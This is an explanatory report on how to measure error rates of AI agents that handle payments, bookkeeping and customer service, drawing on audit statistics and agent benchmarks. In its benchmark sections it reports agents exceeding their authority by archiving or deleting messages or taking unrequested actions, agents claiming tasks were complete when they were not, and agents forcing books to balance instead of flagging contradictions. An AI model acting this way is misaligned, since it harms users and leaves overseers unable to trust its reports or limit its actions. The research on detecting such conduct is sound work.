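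A reviewer who checks 100 of the month's 10,000 invoice payments and finds nothing wrong can therefore rule out an error rate above 3 percent, which still allows up to 300 wrong payments worth $600,000. Showing that the agent meets the Princeton researchers' lower standard of 99.9 percent takes 3,000 checks without an error. Showing that it meets their upper standard of 99.999 percent takes 300,000, which means checking every payment for two and a half years.

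These figures assume that the reviewer spots every wrong payment. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the reviewer spots only half of the wrong payments, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If the reviewer compares each payment with a ledger that contains the same wrong supplier, no number of clean checks would rule out that error.

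Detecting a change in the error rate takes more checks still. *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of cases needed in each of two groups to tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂:

n = (a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. Setting *a* to 1.96 gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and setting *b* to 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.5 and 1 percent, *n* is about 4,700 checked payments in each period, with about 24 errors in one and 47 in the other. At 100 checks a month, each period would last almost four years. Meanwhile, the higher rate would produce 50 extra wrong payments a month, worth $100,000.

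### The cost of delay

How much a late signal costs depends on whether the error repeats. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the invoice company pays 2 percent of its invoices wrongly, or about seven a day. It recovers 95 percent of a wrong payment noticed after one day and 60 percent of one noticed after 90 days, with a steady decline in between. The table compares random slips with a systematic error that the company corrects as soon as someone notices it.

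| Error | Detection delay | Wrong payments in 90 days | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 1 day for each slip | 600 | $60,000 |
| Random slips | 90 days for each slip | 600 | $480,000 |
| Systematic error | 1 day | 7 | About $700 |
| Systematic error | 90 days | 600 | $270,000 |

For random slips, delay changes only how much money the company can recover. Finding one slip sooner doesn't prevent the next, so there are 600 either way. For the systematic error, delay also increases the number of wrong payments, so a delay 90 times as long makes the loss about 400 times as large. If the company can identify all the affected payments, the loss after 90 days is still smaller than for random slips found equally late, because the company finds recent wrong payments as well as old ones.

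The number of transactions made before someone notices an error matters more than the number of days. A trading program can make a ruinous number of wrong trades within an hour, as Knight Capital's did in 2012. By contrast, a company that buys houses at prices set by a model, as Zillow did, learns what each house was worth only at resale.

Late signals also make it hard to judge a change to the agent. If the company installs a new version on 1 March and suppliers take six weeks to send reminders, no reminders about the new version's work will have arrived by mid-March, however badly it performs. Technology companies face this problem when they test a feature meant to keep customers for years. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), waiting is costly, but an early decision rests on the few outcomes already known and on short-term signals for everyone else. Companies often combine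 such signals into a surrogate index, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of the long-run outcome.

If no outcomes are known yet, the company has to base that prediction on earlier customers. The prediction works only if early signals still relate to later outcomes as they did for those customers, and a new version of an agent may change that relationship. For example, the old version's mistakes may usually have led the bank to reject a payment, so few rejections meant few errors. If the new version's mistakes are more often payments to real but wrong suppliers, which the bank accepts, rejections will fall even if errors don't.

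### Optimising a flawed signal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (as quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In the refund example, complaints are a fair sign of trouble while nobody is trying to reduce them, but an agent that eliminates them by paying everyone makes five times as many errors as the careful agent.

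Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional kind, part of the winner's score is due to error. A company that tries 20 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the fewest complaints has partly selected for luck. In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes, as when the refund agent pays everyone. In the causal kind, the measure accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it, like the clicks of eBay's regular customers. In the adversarial kind, other people exploit the measure. For example, a fraudster who learns that invoices under $10,000 are paid without human review will send one for $9,900.

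Choosing from more options can turn a useful signal into a harmful one. For example, a purchasing agent might buy from the cheapest listing in a market where one listing in 1,000 is fraudulent and priced below every genuine offer. If the agent compares five listings, it has a 0.5 percent chance of choosing a fraud. If it compares 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent. A company that tested the rule on 100 listings would probably have seen no fraud and concluded that a low price was a sign of a good purchase.

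*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) generalises this result by treating the score as the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that harder selection does little harm. When large errors are more common than equally large real improvements, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among them a higher score goes with a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case in which the score stays informative however hard one selects. Whether optimising an imperfect signal is harmful therefore depends on the largest errors, which a company will rarely have seen in its ordinary data.

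### Auditing a fast signal against a slow one

A company can still use a flawed signal well if it keeps measuring the flaw. TikTok buys advertising to attract new users, and its attribution system reports daily how many users each channel brought in. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, found that these counts consistently exceeded the number of extra users measured by experiments. The experiments are too slow and costly to run everywhere all the time, so TikTok uses them to correct the daily counts. If a channel gets credit for 1,000 new users and an experiment shows that 600 of them would not have joined otherwise, the correction is a 40 percent reduction. For days without an experiment, a model estimates the correction from variables that track how fast the platform grows unaided.

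Li and colleagues tested each version of the model on later experiments that were not used to build it, and the corrected counts were much closer to the experimental results than the raw counts. After TikTok adjusted its budgets, the share of credited users who would have joined anyway fell by about 15 percentage points, though other changes may have contributed.

The audit has to test more than correlation because, according to *proxymate* (2026), a fast measure can track the true outcome closely and still be systematically too high or too low. But the paper also reports four applications in which checked or corrected measures support about 7,500 experiments a year. *PROXIMA* (2026) recommends testing a measure on past experiments to see how often it would have led to the right decision. It also recommends continuing to monitor the measure, because its reliability can decline as users and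 products change.

The invoice company's fast signals are the bank's acceptances and the matches between ledger and statement. A better but slower signal would be to ask 300 randomly chosen suppliers a month whether they received what they were owed. The company would have to contact whoever sent the invoice, using details from outside the agent's own records, because an error in those records could lead it to ask the wrong supplier about the wrong payment. The first month's answers would almost certainly reveal a systematic error affecting 2 percent of payments, but would have only about a one-in-four chance of revealing one affecting 0.1 percent, or ten payments a month.

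## Error rates in simulated customer-service and banking transactions

Researchers can measure how often agents get transactions wrong by having them change a practice database. The researchers write a task, such as moving a passenger to a later flight, and work out what the database should contain after the task is done correctly. In customer-service tests, the agent talks to a simulated customer, a second language model following a script, and uses tools to change the database. A program then compares the database with the correct version, so the agent can use any sequence of steps that produces the right final state.

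*Agent-Diff* (2026) describes a strict form of this comparison. A program lists every record that the agent added, changed or deleted and checks the list against the changes the task required. The agent fails the task if it made any extra change, except to fields that vary between runs, such as timestamps. An agent that issued the right refund but also cancelled the customer's return flight would fail, even if the customer seemed satisfied.

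The agent sees its tools' replies, including error messages, but it doesn't see its grade or any later sign of a mistake, such as a bank returning a payment or a supplier complaining. The results are therefore error rates without outcome feedback, and they most closely describe an agent whose work nobody checks.

### The same refund, five times

Rabanser and colleagues used this design to measure more than the average success rate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each one five times on every task. One of their two test sets was τ-bench, in which an airline's agent issues refunds, changes bookings and processes cancellations. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. The second set, GAIA, consists of research questions that require browsing the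 web and working with files.

They divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works when a tool times out, a data field is renamed or a request is reworded. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

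To measure the consistency of outcomes, they take the share *p* of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which can be at most 0.25, so they score each task as

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

and average over tasks. Suppose an agent approves a valid refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in the other two. Then *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.04. Four approvals out of five would score 0.36, and five would score 1. So would none, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, and the final version corrects it. Five runs are still few. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 rather than zero, because some tasks would come out four to one or five to nil by luck.

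Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy climbed on both. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers both test sets, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, but the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are only loosely comparable because the two scales differ. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. With a poor agent already scoring this high, the measure has little room to rise.

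Most of the models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

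### Wrong amounts and stated confidence

To assess safety, a language model checked the full record of each τ-bench run for breaches of four rules. The agent had to charge and refund the correct amounts, make no unauthorised changes, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get round the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke far fewer rules overall, and severe violations were rare.

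The safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations, where the worst violations have a severity of 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 2 percent of runs, with an average severity of 0.25, scores 0.995. An agent that breaks a rule in 0.5 percent of runs, always with a severity of 1, gets the same score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score so that averaging does not hide rare disasters, but as this example shows, the safety score can hide them too. A company would want to see the frequency and severity of violations separately.

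The researchers also asked each agent, after it finished, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80 percent confidence succeeds 80 percent of the time. Discrimination measures whether it reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and reports 70 percent confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help a reviewer choose which refunds to check.

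Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent with no discrimination would give a success higher confidence than a failure half the time. The 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard do so between 54 and 75 percent of the time, and the most accurate agent is one of the two at 54 percent. If a company had a person review only that agent's least confident decisions, the reviewer would find errors barely faster than by checking decisions at random.

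### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether their errors are systematic or random. A company can find the tasks on which an agent always fails and give them to a person, but it cannot do so when the failures are random. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would not need a separate science of reliability, since it would also be consistent and could safely be certain of everything. But they note that current models are far from perfect, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

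The six most accurate agents on the leaderboard are also the six with the highest overall reliability, though in a different order. Capability therefore seems to bring a good deal of reliability with it. However, two agents that are each right about 50 percent of the time have outcome consistencies of 0.67 and 0.55. Capability is a poor guide for a company choosing between two good agents or deciding which of an agent's results to check.

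### A bank with 698 documents

τ-bench gives the agent most of its tools and procedures at the start. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, made the agent look for them. Their test, τ-Banking, has 97 tasks at an invented bank whose products, procedures and internal rules fill 698 documents. The average task draws on about 19 documents and takes nine or ten tool calls. Some tools are missing from the agent's initial list, so it can use them only after finding a document that mentions them.

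In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet containing bank cards asks the agent to freeze a card. The agent has to find the rules for that type of card, then check the transaction history against them. Given that history, the rules require the agent to cancel the card instead, using a tool it has found in the documents. An agent that freezes the card as asked fails the task because the correct database shows a cancelled card.

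Another task shows how long the correct sequence can be. A customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The agent must:

1. Verify the customer's identity and record the verification.
2. Check for open disputes and for replacement cards on order, either of which would block the closure.
3. Look up the accounts and find an unpaid balance of $75, which also blocks it.
4. Pay the $75 from the customer's checking account, with the customer's agreement.
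5. Check whether the bank has recorded a reason for closing this card in the past year, in which case the rules allow no offer to keep the customer.
6. Ask for the reason and record it as the annual fee.
7. See that the customer has held the card for three years, which qualifies for a one-year fee waiver, and offer it.
8. Record the waiver with the right expiry date when the customer accepts, and leave the card open.

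This takes 15 tool calls, seven of which only unlock other tools. An agent that paid the balance and closed the card would have done everything the customer asked. At a real bank this would be a silent error, because the customer doesn't know that the waiver exists and would have no reason to complain.

In the results Shi and colleagues published in March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5 percent of tasks on a single attempt. The highest pass^4, the chance of succeeding on all four attempts, was 13.4 percent. Later models have done better. Sierra, the company behind the test, reports 37.4 percent for GPT-5.5 in its update *τ-knowledge*. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, was 51.3 percent on 1 December 2026.

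| Source | Agent | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, searching the documents (best of several search methods) | 25.5% | 13.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Opus, with the right documents supplied | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| Sierra | GPT-5.5, searching the documents | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Artificial Analysis | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – |

The set-ups differ somewhat, so the rows give only a rough measure of progress.

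The four-attempt figures are low, but they are much higher than they would be if every task were equally hard for the agent. The agent with the 13.4 percent score succeeded in 24.7 percent of its single attempts. At that rate, with equally hard tasks, it would have succeeded in all four attempts on fewer than 0.4 percent of tasks. It actually did so on 13 of the 97, and those 13 account for more than half of its successes. A bank that could identify such tasks in advance might reasonably let the agent handle them and give the rest to people, although four successes in a row are weak evidence that a fifth will follow.

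Supplying the right documents raised the best score to only 39.7 percent, so finding the rules is just part of the difficulty. Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures by cause. About 23 percent involved poor searching or unwarranted assumptions, such as that a question about referral bonuses was about credit cards. About 14.5 percent involved products that affect one another, and about 5 percent involved steps taken in the wrong order.

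Another 4 percent came from agents believing what the customer said. In one task, the agent opens a dispute over a transaction, and the system shows that the dispute is under review. The customer then says that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the credits. Many agents applied the credits without checking the disputes' status. Sierra also describes failures in which an agent completes the task but also takes an unrequested action, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card.

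### Half the tasks, most of the checks

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,150 tasks in a simulated company with 164 database tables and 512 tools. The tasks cover customer service, human resources, IT support, email and other areas. For each task, experts wrote database queries that check whether the agent reached the goal, kept the records consistent, respected permissions and avoided side effects. The best of 14 models completed 37.4 percent of tasks in a favourable set-up that gave each agent only the tools it needed. Success was lower on longer tasks.

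Newer models complete up to about half of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, which runs its own version of the test, listed a top score of 51.1 percent for Claude Fable 5 at the start of December 2026. When that version launched in July, *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reported success rates of 58 percent for email but only 26 percent for human resources, where policies are stricter.

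An agent fails a task if it fails a single check. One task is to prepare for an audit by creating a folder with four documents, giving two auditors access to it, and marking two IT incidents as resolved. An agent that put a fifth file in the folder, or marked the incidents as closed, would score zero. The leading model at launch passed 79 percent of checks but only 51 percent of tasks. If it had missed checks at random, it would have passed about 31 percent of tasks with five checks each, so its misses were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

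Some of the errors would be hard to notice in a working company. Malay and colleagues describe agents that create a record without looking up the one it should belong to. One agent, asked to add a human-resources topic to a category, did not check which categories existed and inserted a topic attached to none. Other agents reported that a task was complete before they had finished it.

Thirty of the tasks are impossible because a policy forbids them or something they need, such as a tool, is unavailable. The agent should refuse these tasks and change nothing, which the best model did 53.9 percent of the time. The figure is imprecise with only 30 tasks, but it suggests that agents should be tested separately on whether they refuse impossible tasks. An invoice agent faces the same choice when no supplier in its records matches the invoice.

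### Acting beyond what the user allowed

An agent can also complete a task correctly but take unauthorised actions along the way. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina measured how often this happens. Their paper opens with the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but also archives several threads and deletes some messages. Nothing important is lost, so a test for harm alone would not detect the unauthorised actions.

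The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, travel and office work. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that exceed the instruction. Most tasks also put some pressure on the agent, usually through something ordinary, such as a note in a file or a message from a colleague. The software doesn't block the forbidden actions, so the result depends on the agent's own conduct, but every task can be completed without them. A simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

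Four models attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the records, with help from programs that compared files before and after each run. A person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing Claude's verdicts, and in 97 of them agreed with Claude about whether the agent had overstepped.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for one GPT-5.6 Sol set-up to 26.6 percent for one GLM 5.3 set-up. Three of the models completed about 95 percent of tasks, but completion was unrelated to whether agents exceeded their authority, which they did in 19.1 percent of completed runs. More reasoning effort had almost no effect on the rate. In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressure (23.5 percent) than when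 someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent), so defences against attackers would not address much of the problem.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that did not. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and area of work. Asking may not be the cause, since agents may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easier to see. The simulated user also refuses every proposal that goes too far, while a busy manager might approve some.

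All the tasks derive from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, so the result doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them. The figure may also be too low for these tasks, since the judge looked only for the actions on each list. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark of 648 tasks, each with a tempting unauthorised shortcut. On 86 percent of them, at least one run succeeded without the agent exceeding its authority, so the overstepping was usually avoidable.

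### From a test score to a company's error rate

These percentages don't show the share of payments that an agent would get wrong at work, because a failed task may involve a wrong change to a record or only an unfinished job, which a customer would probably notice. Most headline scores combine the two, but a company needs separate figures because wrong changes can cost money without anyone knowing, while unfinished jobs mainly cause delays.

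The scores also depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. Sierra notes that leading models routinely pass 80 percent of tasks in τ-bench's older airline, retail and telecom sets, while the best score it reports on the banking set is 37.4 percent. Researchers write hard tasks on purpose, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. A bank's ordinary work presumably includes many simpler requests that the same agents would handle better. Reviewers confirmed that each banking task has a solution, but this doesn't show how often a trained clerk would find it.

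Simulated customers are another source of doubt, though perhaps a smaller one. Shi and colleagues had two people examine 194 conversations, and they found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have prevented success. But the simulated customers write clearly and vary little in expertise, and real customers may be harder to understand.

If an answer key is wrong, a correct agent fails the task and its confidence in its answer counts as overconfidence. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 sound ones, accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks, and measured predictability and safety improved for almost every model. Answer keys can also leak. Princeton found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a stored file and copies on the web, and blocked both.

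With only 26 airline tasks, an agent that passed them all could still have a true failure rate as high as about 11 percent on similar tasks, at 95 percent confidence. Running each task five times does little to lower that limit, because the repeats measure only how consistent the agent is on those 26 tasks.

Finally, the tests end when the agent stops, with no approval gate, reconciliation or complaints department to catch its mistakes. Their error rates therefore include every wrong change the agent makes, even those a real company might later correct. A company has to measure what share of wrong changes its own checks catch to know how many would remain.

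## Long simulated jobs in which errors stay in the record

The tests in the previous section start each task with a fresh database, so a mistake in one task cannot affect the next. In a real company's books, mistakes carry over, so if an agent records a $2,000 invoice twice in March, the books still show $2,000 too much owed at the start of April, and any forecast made that month starts from the wrong figure. Some researchers have therefore had agents work with the same documents, accounts or simulated company for a long period, and measured the state of the record at the end.

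### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), by Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft, tested 19 models on long sequences of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including ledgers, recipes and sheet music. Scoring an edit usually requires someone to prepare the correct result in advance. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by pairing each edit with its inverse. A model that does both correctly should reproduce the starting document, so its output can be checked against the original.

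One of the documents is a ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip with it goes as follows:

1. The model receives the ledger, along with some related but irrelevant documents, and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order.
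3. A program converts the merged ledger and the original into structured records and scores their similarity. Changes of layout that leave the meaning intact do not lower the score.
4. The merged ledger, with any errors it now contains, goes into the next round trip, which might convert the amounts to euros and back.

After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, the three best models were Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.9 percent), Claude Opus 4.6 (73.1 percent) and GPT-5.4 (71.5 percent). The average loss was about 25 percent for these three and about half for all 19 models. The score gives some parts of a document more weight than others, so a 25 percent loss does not mean that a quarter of the entries were wrong.

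In most round trips a model preserved the document almost perfectly, but in a few it lost 10 points or more at once. These large drops account for about 80 percent of the total loss. By the end, they had occurred in 38 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55 percent of GPT-5.4's. Results on short tests poorly predicted results on long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 percent after one round trip, but 48.3 and 64.1 percent after ten.

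If GPT-5.4 had lost the same share in every round trip as in its first, it would have finished at about 56 percent instead of 71.5. Compounding the first loss therefore overstates the damage here, probably because most of the failures fall on documents and edits that are much harder than the rest.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. In a ledger, an altered entry can be harder to find than a missing one, because a simple program can detect a missing entry by counting, but a changed date or payee leaves both the count and the total unchanged.

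The round-trip method also misses some errors. If a model puts a taxi fare in the food file, merging the files still restores the ledger perfectly, but anyone who used the food file before the merge would have had the wrong total. Laban and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove that the first edit was good.

The figures may overstate or understate the risk to a company's accounts. The models in the main experiment returned whole files, so every edit put the whole document at risk. Accounting software keeps entries in a database, where an agent can change one record and leave the rest alone. On the other hand, the documents were only a few thousand tokens (word fragments) long, and results worsened with length. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4 percent on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 percent on documents of 10,000.

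The newest models in the experiment date from early 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 percent for GPT-4o to 71.5 percent for GPT-5.4 in 16 months, so current models probably lose less.

### Why Python programs survived

Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98 percent on Python programs, and Python was the only one of the 52 domains in which most models did so well. Feedback during the work cannot explain this result, because the models in the main experiment only received and returned text. They could not run programs, so they never saw an error message. The result seems to fit Brooker's feedback loop hypothesis only because a program that contains a mistake often fails with such a message when it is run.

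Feedback during training might explain why models do better in some fields than others. Laban and colleagues note that models tend to do best in fields where a program can score their practice attempts, such as Python. Other explanations fit equally well. Models have presumably read far more Python than bookkeeping, and they also did relatively well on documents with a dense, repetitive structure, such as chess games and descriptions of molecules. The experiment was not designed to separate these causes.

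Another experiment gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Their final scores fell by about 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell by 3. This is weak evidence against feedback, because an agent would learn that the ledger had lost an entry only if it wrote a program to check. The agents wrote files by hand more often than they ran code, and they had to read two to five times as much text, which tends to reduce accuracy.

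A better test would also have supplied the check. Splitting a ledger by category should leave the number of entries and their total unchanged, and a few lines of code could confirm both before the agent saves its work. That would catch a lost entry or a single wrong amount, but not a changed date.

### A year of monthly closes

At the end of each month, accountants close the books by recording the last transactions, reconciling the accounts with outside records, and settling the next month's starting balances. In July 2025, the New York company Penrose released AccountingBench, which tests language models on this job. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes the data as a year of records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The benchmark used a certified accountant's work as the standard.

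In its launch post, reproduced on the forum site frontpage, Penrose reported that Claude 4 and Grok 4 came within 1 percent of the accountant's figures in the first month. Over the following months, all the models made "compounding errors" and drifted well away from the correct figures. Each month's books start from the previous month's, so even a 1 percent error carries forward. For a company with $5 million in yearly revenue, that could put about $4,000 in the wrong place before the second month begins.

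AccountingBench is one of the few such tests to use real records, but the records came from one company and the models tested are now old. Newer models do much better on separate accounting tasks. In a guest post for CFO.com, Chun, finance chief of the accounting-software company DualEntry, reports testing 19 models on 101 tasks such as classifying a transaction or reconciling a bank statement. GPT-4 scored 39.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, scored 79.2 percent. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) gives later scores of 84.2 percent for Grok 4.5 and 83.2 percent for Claude Fable 5. These tasks don't start from books that the same agent kept the month before, so the scores can't show whether newer models still drift.

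Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a test closer to the real job, a month-end close in a fictional company, with tasks that more than 40 accounting professionals wrote and solved. It attributes 79.2 percent of Claude Fable 5's failures, and 75.0 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly to faulty reasoning. In one kind of failure, a model finds a discrepancy and then leaves it out of the final journal entry, or contradicts it. Better access to documents would not prevent this, because the model already had the information. Other spreadsheet work is also difficult. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists a top score of 38.3 percent, for Gemini 4 Argon, on a test that asks for answers a professional could rely on.

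### Feedback that pushes towards a balance

An agent that knows the books must balance can make them balance incorrectly, for example by ignoring a document that doesn't fit. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this. Each task covers a single month, quarter or year, so the agent doesn't carry over mistakes from earlier periods, but the experiment shows how bookkeeping models respond to feedback.

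The model receives a bundle of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other papers for an invented business. It has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, and report the final balance sheet. In about a third of the 710 bundles, the researchers planted a contradiction, such as an invoice with the wrong total. In those cases, the correct response is to name the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

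GPT-5 did best, with 46 percent of its balance sheets exactly right. Several other models wrote good entries and then added them up wrongly. DeepSeek Chat's entries added up to the right balance sheet in 47.3 percent of cases, but the balance sheet it reported was right in only 6.7 percent.

The researchers then gave three models feedback from a program that added up each model's own entries and listed any differences from its balance sheet. For instance, the balance sheet might show current assets of $48,500 when the entries came to $51,300. The feedback included nothing about the correct answer, and each model could revise its work once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

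The same feedback made the models worse at identifying contradictions. Of 23 contradictory bundles, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified 12 fewer than before, Qwen 3 235B four fewer and Gemini 3 Flash three fewer, though the last difference could be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that a list of differences led the models to reconcile the figures instead of questioning the documents. A company could reduce this risk by having a separate checker look for contradictions before the agent sees any totals.

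Totals can also be correct when the evidence cited for them is poor. Among Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount, 52 percent cited the wrong documents. An auditor who followed those citations could not confirm the entries.

### Eleven years as a finance chief

In the tests so far, the researchers decided what feedback the models received, but in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the agent. Their simulation, EnterpriseArena, puts an agent in charge of a lending company's finances for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month the agent can close the books, try to raise money, or pass. It can also look up the cash balance, old reports and market conditions, and make forecasts. Only closing the books gives it an accurate statement of the company's profits and debts.

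A run ends with a score of zero if the company's cash falls below zero. Otherwise, the score is five times the last year's revenue, plus the remaining cash, minus $5,000 for each look-up or forecast. About one run in six lasted the full 132 months. The table gives the results for two human players and six of the 11 models.

| Player | Months spent closing the books | Months passed | Runs that survived |
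|---|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | 94.3% | 2.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1% | 58.4% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 69.5% | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20.1% | 76.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 82.9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 94.8% | 20% |

On average, the 11 models closed the books in 12.5 percent of months. (The paper's own average of 19.3 percent includes the human players.) In about 81 percent of months they passed, neither closing the books nor trying to raise money, so they could apparently have closed the books in those months without giving anything up.

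The human players and the models could all see an exact, current cash balance. But they couldn't tell from the balance alone whether a dip was temporary or the business was losing money on every loan. New funding took one to six months to arrive, so an agent that waited until the balance looked dangerous might have been too late. GPT-5.4 explored at the start, then did almost nothing until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B made repeated forecasts from an optimistic plan but never closed the books to check whether the plan was right.

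Closing the books frequently was not enough to survive. Mistral-Small-24B closed them in a fifth of the months and failed in every run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro closed them half as often and survived half its runs. The human players also built up far more cash before the economy worsened. Most of the models failed when it did. The human players may have had an advantage because they were probably the two experts who checked the simulation for realism, whose stated experience matches theirs.

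Han and colleagues also emphasize that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, beat one more than 40 times its size. With about five runs per model, the small model survived four times and the larger one once. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about a fifth of the time if the two models were equally good.

### Five hundred days in charge of a company

Newer models make more use of the information available to them but still fail often. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a simulated software company for 500 days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates contracts, and it can write programs to analyse the company's database. Its score is the cash left at the end.

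The agent cannot see how satisfied its customers are and has to infer this from cancellations, support requests and social media posts, often weeks after the decision that caused them. At the start of each simulated week, the software also clears the agent's history, except for a file of notes the agent keeps.

Each model had three runs, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8's with $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both its other runs, so its best result is weak evidence of what an owner could expect.

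There is good evidence that the stronger models learned from the company's records. On day 231, Claude Opus 4.8 counted renewals and cancellations among its longest-standing customers. It found that 71 percent of those due to renew on one plan had cancelled, compared with 3 percent on another, and used these rates to forecast the next week's income. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 also put more of their advertising money into the most effective channel than random choice would, while three weaker models put in less. The same two models were also much better at forecasting their cash four weeks ahead. But these comparisons cover only five of the 16 models and can't show how much the better analysis contributed to the results.

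A program that followed fixed rules, with no language model, made $15.8 million and beat every agent. It had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the rules in the simulator and kept the best one, while each agent had to find a strategy during a single pass through the 500 days. Final cash was an excellent outcome signal for that search, which could score each complete strategy quickly and accurately and start again after a failure, but a poor one for an agent that would receive it only once.

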